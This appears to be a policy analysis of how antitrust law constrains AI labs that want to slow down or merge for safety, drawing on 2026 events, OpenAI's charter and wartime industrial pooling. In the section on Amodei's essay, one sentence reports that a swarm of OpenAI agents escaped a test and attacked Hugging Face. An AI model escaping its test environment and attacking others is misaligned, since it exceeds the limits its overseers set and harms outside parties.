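Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890 bans agreements that restrain trade. Courts read it as banning only unreasonable restraints, and they judge most cooperation under a "rule of reason", weighing its benefits to competition against its harms. Companies that share technical information about a danger usually pass this test, because each still decides for itself what to make and what to charge.

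Competing labs already cooperate on some safety work. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and six large companies exchange safety information through an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, lists other ways to cooperate, such as reporting accidents to one another and pooling compute for safety tests. He argues that fear of an antitrust case may deter useful cooperation even where that fear has little legal basis.

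Some shared safety work carries more antitrust risk. AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, a critical commentary, points out that a company that helps set a safety threshold gains influence over when a competitor's model can meet it. Labs therefore face much less legal risk when they warn each other about a flaw than when they agree to release nothing until a committee of rivals approves.

### Agreeing to slow down

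Any lab may slow down on its own, but an agreement between competitors to do so could violate antitrust law. Courts treat some agreements, including price fixing and limits on output, as illegal "per se", meaning they don't consider whether the agreement did any good. Holland & Knight, a law firm, warns that a court could classify an agreement to slow AI development as a limit on output, in which case a safety justification would be unlikely to make it legal. A court would be much less likely to treat an agreement to invest jointly in safety research this way if each lab kept its own timetable.

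Even under the rule of reason, *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978) would be a problem for the labs. The engineers' society had forbidden its members to bid against each other on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings. The Supreme Court rejected this defence because Congress had already chosen competition. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Sherman Act. The labs' main argument for slowing down together, that competition makes AI dangerous, is uncomfortably close to the engineers' argument.

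Violating section 1 of the Sherman Act can be a crime, with up to ten years in prison for individuals. Prosecutors mostly reserve criminal charges for secret cartels, so private lawsuits would be a greater risk for labs that announced an agreement publicly. Plaintiffs who win these lawsuits recover three times their losses.

### Merging

Section 7 of the Clayton Act of 1914 forbids acquisitions whose effect "may be substantially to lessen competition, or to tend to create a monopoly". It covers purchases of assets as well as shares, so the labs could not avoid it by moving their frontier teams and chips into a joint venture.

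The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index. They square each company's percentage market share and add the results. Four labs with shares of 30, 30, 25 and 15 percent would have a score of 900 + 900 + 625 + 225, or 2,650.

| Merger | Score afterwards | Increase |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,650 | – |
| The two smallest labs | 3,400 | 750 |
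| The two largest labs | 4,450 | 1,800 |
| All four | 10,000 | 7,350 |

The agencies presume that a merger is illegal if it leaves the score above 1,800 and raises it by more than 100, under 2023 guidelines that the FTC kept when Trump returned to office. This market's score is already above 1,800, and even a merger of the two smallest labs would raise it by far more than 100. The result would be the same under the looser 2010 thresholds of 2,500 and 200 points.

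The companies could try to rebut the presumption, probably starting by arguing for a wider market that included Chinese models and free downloadable ones, which would reduce their shares. They could also claim that one of them was about to fail and had no other buyer, but investors have been too willing to fund the labs for that to be convincing. Arguing that the merger would improve safety would not help much, because the Supreme Court said in *United States v. Philadelphia National Bank* (1963) that wider social or economic benefits cannot save a merger that substantially lessens competition.

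A friendly administration might decide not to sue, but states and private plaintiffs could still sue. The Supreme Court ruled in *California v. American Stores* (1990) that a state could seek to break up a supermarket merger that the FTC had already cleared. In 2026 the Justice Department settled its monopoly case against Live Nation, the concert company that owns Ticketmaster. A group of states continued the case and won a jury verdict, as Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026) reports.

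Consolidation would nevertheless have one legal advantage over pacing. Section 1 of the Sherman Act applies only to agreements between separate companies, so a lawfully merged lab could slow down as much as it liked. State ownership would avoid more of the antitrust problem, because the Supreme Court held in 2004 that the Postal Service, as part of the federal government, was not subject to the antitrust laws. A government department that ran the labs could probably rely on that ruling, but a privately owned supervised developer could not.

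### Shields that already exist

Under the National Cooperative Research and Production Act, courts must judge research joint ventures by the rule of reason, which weighs their effects on competition, rather than treat them as automatically illegal. If the members notify the antitrust agencies, anyone who sues them successfully can recover only actual losses instead of triple that amount. But the Act generally does not protect agreements that restrict what members research outside the venture. A shared training facility might therefore qualify for protection. To consolidate, however, the labs would also have to promise to train nowhere else, and that promise probably would not qualify.

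A company can also ask the Justice Department for a business review letter stating whether the department currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2020 the department cleared six drug companies to share information about factory capacity for Covid antibody treatments. These letters don't bind states or private plaintiffs, and the department can change its mind.

In 2014, the Justice Department and the FTC said in a joint statement that properly designed sharing of technical cybersecurity threat information was unlikely to cause antitrust problems. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the statement is a useful template for sharing model vulnerabilities and incident reports, but it does not settle whether labs may coordinate the pace of development or the timing of releases. In 2024, the agencies withdrew their broader guidelines on cooperation between competitors. Winston & Strawn's *FTC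 And DOJ Request Public Comments* (2026) describes the inquiry the agencies opened in February into what should replace those guidelines.

Section 708 of the DPA offers stronger protection. It lets the government sponsor a voluntary agreement among competitors after finding conditions that may directly threaten national defence or preparedness. The government sponsor chairs the meetings and keeps a full transcript, and the Justice Department and the FTC can monitor them. Before the agreement takes effect, the attorney general must find that nothing less anticompetitive could reasonably achieve its purpose. The agreement lapses after five years unless officials renew it.

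A company that follows such an agreement has a defence against federal and state antitrust claims, including private ones. It has to prove that it stayed within the agreement and obeyed the rules, and it loses the defence if it acted in order to violate antitrust law. The Federal Emergency Management Agency sponsored an agreement of this kind in 2020 for pandemic medical supplies.

The labs could probably use section 708 to exchange security information or pool compute for a defence project. Using it to slow development would be harder to justify. The DPA's definition of national defence includes protecting critical infrastructure, so officials could argue that slower development would prevent AI attacks on power stations. But an administration whose AI coordinator worries most about not being first is unlikely to make that finding. Section 708 is also poorly suited to a permanent merger,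 because agreements under it lapse after five years and, unlike the DPA's compulsory orders, it cannot make a reluctant lab take part.

### Antitrust immunity in the Second World War

Companies have good reason to want formal permission. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil Co.* (1940), oil companies that had bought up surplus petrol to raise prices argued that federal officials had known about and approved the scheme. The Supreme Court said that a scheme did not become legal because officials had "winked at" it. By the same reasoning, signing the White House accord would not protect labs that later agreed among themselves to limit training.

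In April 1941 Attorney General Robert Jackson promised not to prosecute companies for cooperation that defence officials had requested and his department had approved. Private plaintiffs could still sue. In June 1942 Congress passed a law that let the chairman of the War Production Board, after consulting the attorney general, certify that particular conduct was necessary to the war. A certificate protected companies from both prosecution and civil suits under the antitrust laws. During the war, the government also had rival companies pool their rubber and aircraft technology.

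The certificates are a good precedent for letting officials quickly approve specified cooperation, but a weaker one for consolidation, because they covered particular acts, officials could withdraw them, and the companies remained separate. In 1942 Congress also suspended the time limit for antitrust prosecutions so that the Justice Department could still bring postponed cases after the war.

### The waiver that Amodei asked for

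In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), which he published on 12 September, Amodei argued that AI had begun to speed up its own development and that safety work needed time to catch up. He was also reacting to an incident in July, when a swarm of OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and attacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. He proposed three steps:

1. Every frontier lab gives outside evaluators the kind of access that employees have. Anthropic committed to this on its own.
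2. Labs in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

The second step raises the antitrust problem. According to Holland & Knight, Amodei suggested that the limits could cover the compute used in training, the structure of training runs and the use of AI to improve AI. He wanted the government to mediate the companies' discussions or at least make them possible. He wrote that the government would not have to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations" (quoted in CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal*).

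*4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* (Miller, 2026) describes Amodei's request as permission for competing labs to discuss joint limits on pace. Amodei did not ask for permission to merge. Each lab would keep its own owners, staff and models, and section 7 of the Clayton Act would apply to a merger as before. The request is therefore weak evidence that the labs want to consolidate.

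The heads of the rival labs quickly supported him. Elon Musk wrote that "Dario is right", Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind endorsed the idea, and Altman said that OpenAI would also admit embedded evaluators. Two days later, Altman said the companies did not need to wait for an antitrust exemption or legislation, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Google face antitrust lawsuit*. The next day, Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that OpenAI had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

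### *Buist v. Anthropic*

On 18 September, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name for xAI) in a federal court in California. They claim the companies broke section 1 of the Sherman Act by agreeing to improve their products more slowly, which would make subscriptions worth less. They want an injunction and triple damages for a nationwide class of subscribers.

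Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the complaint relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the other executives' replies as acceptance. They cite the waiver request as proof that the companies knew they were coordinating, and Altman's refusal to wait for a waiver as proof of intent. They argue that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous", which is essentially the rule from the engineers' case. They do not claim that the safety concerns are fake.

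The plaintiffs' case is weakest on whether the companies made an agreement. Four executives said they favoured a slower pace, but sharing that opinion does not amount to an agreement, and none of the quoted statements commits a company to a particular limit or date. Lehane's remark helps the plaintiffs more, although the companies could have spent those weeks on lawful safety work. The subscribers would also have to show that their chatbots are worse than they would otherwise have been. Companies have a right to lobby for a change in the law, so the waiver request cannot itself be the violation, but a court may let a jury hear about it as evidence of the companies' intent.

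### How the regulators replied

Andrew Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, suspected that the leading companies wanted protection from new competitors. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging", he said. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, thought existing law left enough room for safety work, and offered to meet any lab with a specific concern. He alluded to the 2014 cybersecurity statement, and the department was reportedly considering updated guidance.

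Two Biden-era officials also saw no need for an exemption. Lina Khan, Ferguson's predecessor, said that existing laws already dealt with dangerous and defective products. Jonathan Kanter, the former head of the antitrust division, said that the law does not prohibit legitimate collaboration on safety and security. Miller also thinks the companies have more room for collective safety work than the waiver debate suggests. But none of these views amounts to permission to restrict output, which the labs would need for a joint limit on progress.

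The companies may also have expanded their request beyond a narrow waiver for conversations. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption that would cover a coordinated slowdown.

The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust specialists published in mid-November, found that most opposed an antitrust exemption, though many wanted guidance from the agencies. One doubted that the agencies could weigh safety against lost competition, given the Supreme Court's ruling in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978).

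That month, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei outlined a law that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. If Congress set those limits, the labs could obey them without an agreement among themselves, so they would not need an antitrust exemption.

### Would an exemption entrench the largest labs?

Many critics think the leading companies would use an antitrust exemption to protect their position. Karpf's *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) accepts that commercial racing is dangerous but points out that Anthropic is currently winning the race it wants to slow. Il Foglio's *Creating an AI cartel under the guise of geopolitics* (2026) calls the plan a classic case of raising rivals' costs, since Anthropic accepts a burden and then asks governments to impose it on everyone else. The cost of an audit matters much less to a company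 with billions in revenue than to a start-up.

How much regulation favors the leading labs depends on the rule. A cap on the compute used in the largest training runs would restrict the leaders first and give trailing labs time to catch up. Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026), a hostile column, says that Meta's open models are only about four months behind the best closed ones. A fixed licensing process for every developer would instead favor the leaders. The risk of favoring them is greatest if they choose the rule themselves.

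Supporters can reply that Congress could attach conditions to the exemption: officials would set the limits, any lab that met published standards could join, members could not discuss prices or pay, and the exemption would have an end date. Government supervision would then stop members from using safety as an excuse to exclude rivals. North Carolina's dental board illustrates the danger. Most of its members were practising dentists, and it ordered cheaper competitors to stop whitening teeth, saying it was protecting the public. In 2015 the Supreme Court denied the board antitrust immunity because the state had not actively supervised it.

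The record of supervision is not very encouraging, however. The Civil Aeronautics Board regulated American airlines for 40 years and, as Townhall notes, never approved a new trunk carrier. In 1921 Congress exempted mergers between competing telephone companies from antitrust law if a federal commission approved them. The commission approved nearly all of AT&T's purchases, and AT&T dominated the industry until the government broke it up in 1984.

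An end date and open membership are more reliable than supervision, because they don't require officials to keep watching closely for decades. These two conditions could make an antitrust exemption for pacing reasonably safe. They would do much less for a merger, since a single developer has no rivals to admit and would be hard to split up when the exemption ended. Supporters of consolidation would have to accept that it entrenches one organisation, and rely on public control over its prices, customer access and leadership.

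### Objections from Brussels, London and Beijing

An American exemption would not bind competition authorities abroad. The European Commission reviews large mergers wherever the companies are based, if they have enough sales in Europe. It can fine a company up to 10 percent of its worldwide turnover for completing a deal without approval. It has just overhauled its merger guidelines for the first time in 20 years, according to Mayer Brown's *Antitrust At Scale* (2026). The Commission could also scrutinise a pacing pledge, because EU law covers coordination that falls short of a formal agreement.

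Britain's Competition and Markets Authority blocked Microsoft's purchase of the games company Activision in 2023, though both companies were American, and approved the deal only after Microsoft gave up some streaming rights. The regulator would have a stronger interest in a merger that included Google DeepMind, which is based in London.

China can also stop a deal between foreign companies. In 2018 the American chipmaker Qualcomm abandoned its $44 billion purchase of NXP, a Dutch rival, because China never approved it. OpenAI and Anthropic do not offer their models in China, but Alphabet and Meta earn money from Chinese advertisers, so a joint venture with those two as parents might need Beijing's approval. The labs could perhaps ignore a Chinese refusal, because doing so would put much less of their business at risk than ignoring a European one.

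## Do voluntary pledges to join a rival bind anyone?

OpenAI's charter, which according to Willison (2026) first appeared in April 2018, commits the company to stop competing with a careful rival that is about to build AGI and to assist it instead. This assist clause is the closest thing to a voluntary route into consolidation. It still has some legal standing, but probably nobody could use it to force OpenAI to join a rival.

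### What the clause requires

OpenAI explained in the charter that it feared a race in the last stage of AGI development, with no time for safety precautions. If "a value-aligned, safety-conscious project comes close to building AGI before we do", it will "stop competing with and start assisting this project". That makes four conditions:

1. The project is value-aligned. The charter does not say whose values count, so OpenAI could reject almost any rival whose leaders it distrusted.
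2. The project is safety-conscious. Every leading lab claims to be, but OpenAI could point to a rival's accident or rushed release and disagree.
3. The project is close to building AGI. If the "economically valuable work" in the charter's definition includes plumbing and nursing, a lab with superb software could still be years away.
4. The project gets close before OpenAI does. If both get close at about the same time, OpenAI could argue that the clause does not apply, although a close race is when safety precautions are most likely to suffer.

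In its charter, OpenAI wrote that a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but it left the specifics to "case-by-case agreements". It also didn't specify who would estimate the chance. In practice OpenAI's board would have to do it, with limited knowledge of the rival's unreleased models and with advice from executives who might lose their jobs.

Assisting could mean anything from lending a few safety researchers to handing over chips and weights. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* describes the clause as a way to help other organisations "to advance safety", which suggests something well short of a merger. The charter uses the word "project" rather than "company", so a government-backed developer could qualify, but it would first have to get ahead of OpenAI. The clause could therefore help a supervised developer grow but would not create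 one.

### The argument that a rival had already met the trigger

In March 2026 some critics argued that OpenAI should already have stopped competing. They pointed to Altman's remarks, which suggested that AGI was at most a couple of years away, and to public leaderboards, where rival labs' models ranked above OpenAI's. They concluded that a competitor had met the charter's example of a condition for stopping.

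They had a point about the timescale. The charter requires a probability rather than proof, and a company whose chief executive expects AGI soon cannot easily deny that a leading rival might build it within two years.

The leaderboards are much weaker evidence because they compare released models on particular tasks, which is little help in judging what each lab has in training or which will reach AGI first. One rival's chance of building AGI can also be much lower than the forecast for the whole industry. If AGI were 80 percent likely to arrive somewhere within two years, the strongest competitor might still have only a 40 percent chance of building it. The critics also could not settle whether that competitor was value-aligned, because the charter leaves the question open. They gave OpenAI a good reason to publish its own assessment, but they did not show that the company had broken its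 promise.

Not For Private Gain, a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, had already asked for something similar. In its *Statement on OpenAI’s Restructuring* (2025), former OpenAI employee Page Hedley and three co-authors called on the company to disclose any information about how it would carry out the commitment.

### Is the clause still in force?

Before October 2025, the operating agreement of OpenAI's for-profit arm said that the mission and the charter's principles "take precedence over any obligation to generate a profit", according to *What OpenAI told California's attorney general*. The restructuring turned that arm into a public benefit corporation, whose new founding document, the certificate of incorporation, contains the mission but not the assist clause.

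The clause survived in OpenAI's undertakings to two state attorneys general, who could have gone to court to oppose the restructuring. In its memorandum with the California Attorney General (2025), OpenAI promises to "publish" the charter, which the memorandum says describes the principles the company will use to carry out its mission. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) lists a commitment to "using" those principles. Simply leaving the charter online is less likely to satisfy Delaware's wording. According to Not For Private Gain, a lawyer in the Delaware office called the charter "one of the key concessions".

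On 26 April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that leave out the clause. In the closest passage, OpenAI expects periods when it will need to work with governments, international agencies and "other AGI efforts" to solve serious safety problems before going further, but it does not promise to stop competing (Altman, 2026, *Our principles*). In the first principle, OpenAI says it will resist letting AI "consolidate power in the hands of the few", which a company could cite as a reason not to put its researchers and chips behind a single leader.

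The new principles do not clearly repeal the charter, since they never mention it and OpenAI still had it on its website in late June. Altman promised in the same document to be transparent about when, how and why the company's operating principles change, but he did not explain why the assist clause was missing. The California memorandum also stays in force until both sides agree in writing to end it, so OpenAI could not cancel its undertaking with a blog post.

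OpenAI might be able to rewrite the charter, though. The memorandum requires 21 days' notice before the OpenAI Foundation consents to a change in the company's mission or control, but it does not list charter edits among the changes that need notice. It refers to the charter "as published" at a web address. OpenAI could argue that this means whatever version is posted there at the time, and California could argue that it means the October 2025 text. California has the better argument, because a promise that OpenAI could edit on its own would have been worth very little as a concession.

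### Who could enforce it?

The attorneys general of California and Delaware are the only outsiders who could realistically try to enforce OpenAI's pledge. California could sue over its memorandum with OpenAI in San Francisco's Superior Court. Delaware's attorney general could act on OpenAI's commitments to her office, and she also represents the beneficiaries of Delaware charities, which for the OpenAI Foundation means all of humanity. A rival lab that expected help could not sue under the memorandum, because it applies only to OpenAI and the state.

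80,000 Hours' *OpenAI*, an interview with the lawyer Tyler Whitmer, describes the clause in its introduction as still "binding". Whitmer was more careful, telling the interviewer that he would have liked to see some of the charter in the certificate of incorporation. The Not For Private Gain statement, which he co-wrote, says that the clause would have to be in the certificate to bind the company legally. The clause is best treated as a commitment that the attorneys general can press OpenAI to respect, though its force beyond that is doubtful.

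Whitmer expects that shareholders who together hold at least 2 percent of OpenAI could sue if the directors ignored the safety mission for profit. But most investors with a stake that large would lose money if OpenAI stopped competing, so they are unlikely to sue.

Even a willing judge would have trouble deciding what to order. The charter does not specify how many researchers OpenAI should lend or what it should receive in return, and courts don't usually supply terms that the parties have left for later. A judge might order the directors to consider the clause properly and record their reasons, but would be very unlikely to order OpenAI to combine with Anthropic.

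The Foundation could do more than any court to enforce the clause. It appoints the company's directors, and its Safety and Security Committee can halt the release of a model. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' financial interests. If joining a rival counts as such a question, the directors could honour the clause even at great cost to investors. But nearly the same people sit on both boards, so the Foundation is unlikely to overrule the company often.

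Investors could also resist by removing directors, which takes a two-thirds shareholder vote and is limited to a third of the board in any 12 months. When the Foundation held a 26 percent stake, removing a director it supported would have required about nine-tenths of the other votes. That protection weakens as new funding rounds dilute its stake.

### Stopping alone and assisting a competitor

OpenAI could stop training frontier models without breaking antitrust law, because it would be acting alone. But the "case-by-case agreements" its charter describes for assisting a rival would be contracts between competitors in which one agrees to leave the market. If the rival paid OpenAI a share of its profits, a court might see the payment as buying off a competitor. If OpenAI transferred its chips and frontier team, merger law would apply too.

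The attorneys general could not waive federal antitrust law to enforce the charter. The narrow waiver that Amodei requested would not help much either, since he wanted it for safety conversations. OpenAI could reduce the legal risk by stopping on its own and publishing its safety research, which would help the leading project without a private deal. Publishing would also help every other lab, including ones that OpenAI considered careless.

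Even if OpenAI withdrew, Microsoft could remain a large competitor selling products built on OpenAI's technology. Under the October 2025 terms that Whitmer describes, Microsoft has rights to that technology until 2032 and can commercialise AGI independently.

### Other labs, and the merger talks of November 2023

None of the other four leading American labs is known to have made a comparable promise. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI have published safety policies, but these mainly concern what each company will do with its own models. Anthropic's commitment in September 2026 to admit outside evaluators does not oblige it to join another developer. OpenAI's more recent proposals have also moved towards coordination. Its *Built for broad benefit* supports an organisation that could help the world slow frontier development when needed, which would let the labs remain separate.

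Frontier AI companies have come closest to merging over a few days in November 2023. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November. Press reports that week said the directors had asked Amodei to replace him and had raised the idea of merging OpenAI with Anthropic, which Amodei and other former OpenAI employees had founded. Amodei reportedly turned down both proposals.

Ilya Sutskever, one of the directors who had voted to remove Altman, gave a slightly different account in his 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. He remembered a proposal for Anthropic to merge with OpenAI and take over its leadership, but did not know which side had made contact first. He said he was unhappy with the idea, and that it went no further after Anthropic raised practical obstacles.

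Investors and staff were probably among the obstacles. Microsoft had invested heavily in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google had just invested in Anthropic, so a merger would have had to satisfy three rival cloud companies. Most of OpenAI's staff were also threatening to leave unless Altman returned, and he was back within five days.

The episode is discouraging for voluntary consolidation because OpenAI's non-profit board had full legal control of the company at the time, more than the Foundation has now, and still could not bring about a merger. It did not test the assist clause, however, since the directors were looking for new leadership and not responding to a rival on the verge of AGI.

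### When would a lab gain by joining?

Suppose five labs are racing for a winner-take-all prize worth 100. A lab with a 20 percent chance of winning can expect 20 on average if it keeps racing. If a joint project of all five were certain to win, the lab would gain by joining only with a share worth more than 20.

If five labs split a prize of 100 equally, each gets 20. A lab with an average, one-in-five chance of winning can already expect that much, so it has no financial reason to join. Optimism makes a deal harder, because if each lab thinks it has a 30 percent chance, together they will demand 150. The assist clause is worse than an equal split for the lab that joins, because it doesn't guarantee that lab any share.

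The choice changes if racing is dangerous. Suppose the race has a 30 percent chance of ending in a disaster that destroys the prize, and a joint project would cut this to 10 percent. Racing is then worth 14 (20 × 0.7), while a 20 percent share of the joint project is worth 18 (20 × 0.9). The lab would accept any share above about 16 percent.

So far the lab has counted only its lost prize. If it also treats a disaster as a loss of 100, whoever causes it, racing is worth 14 − 30 = −16. Joining is better, since it is worth −10 even with no share.

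| The lab's situation | Value of racing | Value of not racing |
|---|---|---|
| No risk of disaster; joins for a 20 percent share | 20 | 20 |
| No risk of disaster; joins for a 30 percent share | 20 | 30 |
| Joining cuts the risk from 30 to 10 percent; no share | 14 | 0 |
| Same cut in risk; 20 percent share | 14 | 18 |
| Same cut in risk; disaster also costs the lab 100; no share | −16 | −10 |
| Lab drops out alone, cutting the risk only to 27 percent; disaster costs it 100 | −16 | −27 |

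In the last row, the lab gives up its chance of the prize, but four rivals carry on and the danger hardly falls. A lab that cared a great deal about avoiding disaster could therefore join a project that included all its rivals and still refuse to stop alone. This is consistent with Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), which reports that executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow by themselves.

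The leader is harder to persuade than an average lab. If there were no danger, a leader with a 60 percent chance of winning would want more than 60 percent of a joint project. With the same risks as before, it would accept about 47 percent, or about 24 percent if it also counted a disaster as a loss of 100. The labs could agree on shares early, while nobody knew who would lead, but whichever lab later pulled ahead would have a reason to leave unless a contract or law required it to stay.

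## How did the United States pool private firms in wartime?

An AI lab would join a common project more readily if somebody else paid for it and promised to buy the result. The US government did both for private companies during the world wars. Aircraft makers shared their patents in 1917 and their bomber designs in the 1940s. Oil and tyre companies worked together to create a synthetic rubber industry, and chemical companies made the uranium and plutonium for the atomic bomb.

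### The aircraft patent pool of 1917

The Wright brothers held a patent on a method of balancing an aeroplane in flight, and American courts read it so broadly that most other makers infringed it. Their main rival, Glenn Curtiss, fought the patent for years. He lost his appeal on 13 January 1914, according to the ABA Journal's *Wright Brothers Awarded Patent on Flying Machine*. Curtiss had patents of his own, so the two largest companies could each demand money from everyone else.

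In early 1917 Wright-Martin, which had taken over the Wrights' patent, asked other manufacturers for 5 percent of the price of every aircraft. The army and navy objected, and on 4 March Congress gave them $1 million to acquire the basic patent, by compulsory purchase if necessary. On 23 March the National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics, a government research body, suggested a patent pool, in which manufacturers would license their patents to one another on common terms. *The Wright/Smithsonian Controversy* says the committee offered a royalty of 1.25 percent, which the companies resisted. They gave way because the government was promising large orders if they cooperated and threatening to take the patents otherwise. Wright-Martin and Curtiss agreed in June, two months after the United States entered the war, and immediately won contracts worth millions of dollars.

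Under the final terms, a maker paid $200 for each aeroplane it built. Wright-Martin received $135 of this and Curtiss $40, until each had collected $2 million. The other $25 went to the Manufacturers Aircraft Association, which ran the pool and had the makers as its shareholders. A standard training aircraft cost a little over $5,000, so the fee came to nearly 4 percent. That was not far below Wright-Martin's original demand, but it covered everyone's patents, and the pool soon held almost 200, according to *Fighting Against the 'Air Trust' Stigma*.

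*Patent Wars Sidebar* gives good reasons to doubt the usual story that the patent dispute paralysed the aircraft industry until the government stepped in. Makers had repeatedly told the government that they could fill larger orders if any came. A 5 percent royalty was normal, and the military was already paying 18 percent on machine guns. American companies built 411 aircraft in 1916, about 2,100 in 1917 and about 14,000 in 1918, and the main change in those years was that the government started buying in bulk. The pool removed the risk of lawsuits, but it did not give the country a better aircraft. Most of the 1918 output was trainers, and the main American-built combat aircraft, the DH-4, was a British design.

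The pool continued long after the emergency ended. Congress investigated it several times, and it closed only in 1975, after the Justice Department brought an antitrust case.

### Rival companies building the same bombers

In the Second World War the government asked aircraft makers to share production as well as patents. Boeing had designed the B-17 bomber, but the army wanted more than Boeing could build, so Douglas and Vega, a Lockheed subsidiary, built it too. A joint committee of the three companies coordinated their tools and design changes. Boeing built 6,981 B-17s, Douglas 3,000 and Vega 2,750, for a total of 12,731.

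Consolidated shared production of its B-24 bomber with Douglas, North American and the Ford Motor Company, and together they built more than 18,000. Ford assembled about 6,800 of them in a government-owned factory at Willow Run, near Detroit. Ford also supplied the parts for about 1,900 more, which Consolidated and Douglas assembled elsewhere.

Sharing a finished design was slow work. Consolidated had made its drawings for workers who adjusted parts by hand until they fitted. Ford wanted parts that fitted without adjustment, so its engineers had to redraw much of the aircraft, and the army kept changing the design while they did so. Willow Run completed only a few dozen bombers in 1942, but by 1944 it was turning out more than 400 a month.

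The companies had little reason to refuse. The government paid their costs and a fee, bought every aircraft and often paid for the factory as well. It ended the arrangement in 1945 by cancelling its orders. Ford chose not to buy the Willow Run factory, and Boeing, Douglas and Lockheed resumed competing for airline customers. The companies that designed the aircraft had kept their designs throughout, and every company had kept its own management and shareholders.

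### Synthetic rubber

By April 1942 Japan had cut off almost all of America's natural rubber. Tyres for army lorries and aircraft could not be made without rubber. According to Hucks (1947), an official of the rubber programme, the country needed about 700,000 long tons (each slightly more than a metric tonne) a year, and at the end of 1941 it had 503,000 in stock and another 100,000 at sea.

No American company could solve this alone. The best substitute was Buna S, a German invention made from two chemicals, butadiene and styrene. Standard Oil of New Jersey claimed the American patent rights through an old partnership with the German company I.G. Farben. The tyre makers knew how to turn rubber into tyres, and oil companies were working on ways to get butadiene from petroleum. On 19 December 1941, twelve days after Pearl Harbor, the owners of the main patents pooled them in a government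 corporation, the Rubber Reserve Company. Time credited the Justice Department with pushing them into the deal, though the department would normally be suspicious of such an arrangement.

The first agreement joined Standard Oil with the four largest tyre makers, Goodyear, Goodrich, Firestone and U.S. Rubber. *Synthetic Rubber* (Solo, 1959), an economist's study for a Senate subcommittee, describes the later agreements. The Buna S patents became free to every company that took part and offered its own patents in return. For butadiene, the government paid one-eighth of a cent per pound to cover all patent claims and left the companies to divide the money according to whose process each plant used. A technical adviser or committees were supposed to pass know-how between companies.

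The government owned the synthetic rubber plants, and the companies designed and ran them for their costs plus a fee. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) counts about 51 plants. NIST, the federal standards agency, counts 15, apparently because it leaves out those that made only the ingredients. The plants cost about $700 million, roughly a third of what the atomic bomb cost. NIST repeats a popular claim that the country spent as much on rubber as on the bomb, which could be true only if the rubber figure includes a great deal besides construction.

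Production of the new rubber rose from a few hundred long tons in 1941 to less than 4,000 in 1942, about 181,000 in 1943 and about 670,000 in 1944. ICIS gives 756,000 for 1945, although Solo's figures for butadiene imply about 725,000. Either way, in about three years the companies built an industry that produced more rubber than the country had imported before the war.

The synthetic rubber program was also late. A committee under the financier Bernard Baruch had called for 596,000 tons of synthetic rubber of all types in 1943, when it expected the heaviest fighting, but the plants made 217,000. Solo thought the country had been lucky, because the Allies postponed their invasion of France to 1944. However, Field (2023), in *The U.S. Rubber Famine during World War II*, finds that the shortage damaged American productivity and military capability, and that many people had foreseen the risk.

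Part of the delay came from the choice of process. Butadiene can be made from petroleum or alcohol, and the early plan relied mainly on petroleum, which the oil companies knew best. But petroleum plants needed the same equipment and raw materials as aviation fuel production. The alcohol process was simpler, and plants using it supplied 82 percent of the butadiene in 1943. One of these plants, at Institute, West Virginia, made 131,000 tons in 1944 and took nearly 7,000 men to build, according to the West Virginia Encyclopedia.

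The officials in charge could not judge these technical questions, so they relied on the companies' engineers, who disagreed along company lines. Solo found no case in which Standard Oil's engineers preferred a Sun Oil process, or the reverse. He did not accuse them of dishonesty, and engineers who have spent years on one method usually do believe in it. A supervised developer that inherited five labs' training methods would face the same kind of dispute, and a board without its own experts would have to rely on the judgment of engineers who favored their own lab's method.

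### Did pooling stop the rubber companies from inventing?

Solo's best-known criticism is that government-funded research produced no major invention. By 1952 the government had spent about $40.9 million on this research, of which about $24.4 million went to companies and most of the rest to universities.

He blames the way the agreements paid companies. Suppose company A makes butadiene by its own process and keeps its whole royalty. If it switches to company B's better process, B can claim a share of that royalty. A's costs may fall, but the government was covering those anyway, so A loses money by improving its plant. A company also couldn't earn much from its own inventions, because the pool had a right to them and the royalty was fixed.

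The two biggest improvements in synthetic rubber after the war came from companies that had no research contract with the government. Phillips Petroleum developed "cold rubber", which makes tougher tyres because the ingredients combine at a low temperature. General Tire developed a cheaper rubber extended with oil. Goodrich could have developed both, since it had held nine patents on cold rubber before the war and had employed Emmet Pfau, the chemist behind the oil method. His managers there were not interested in his idea because Goodrich had a government contract covering that kind of rubber and could not have kept the benefits, so Pfau took it to General Tire.

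Solo's most striking example is a synthetic version of natural rubber, which had been the main goal of the government's research for years. Goodrich, Goodyear and Firestone each announced one about six months after the government sold the plants.

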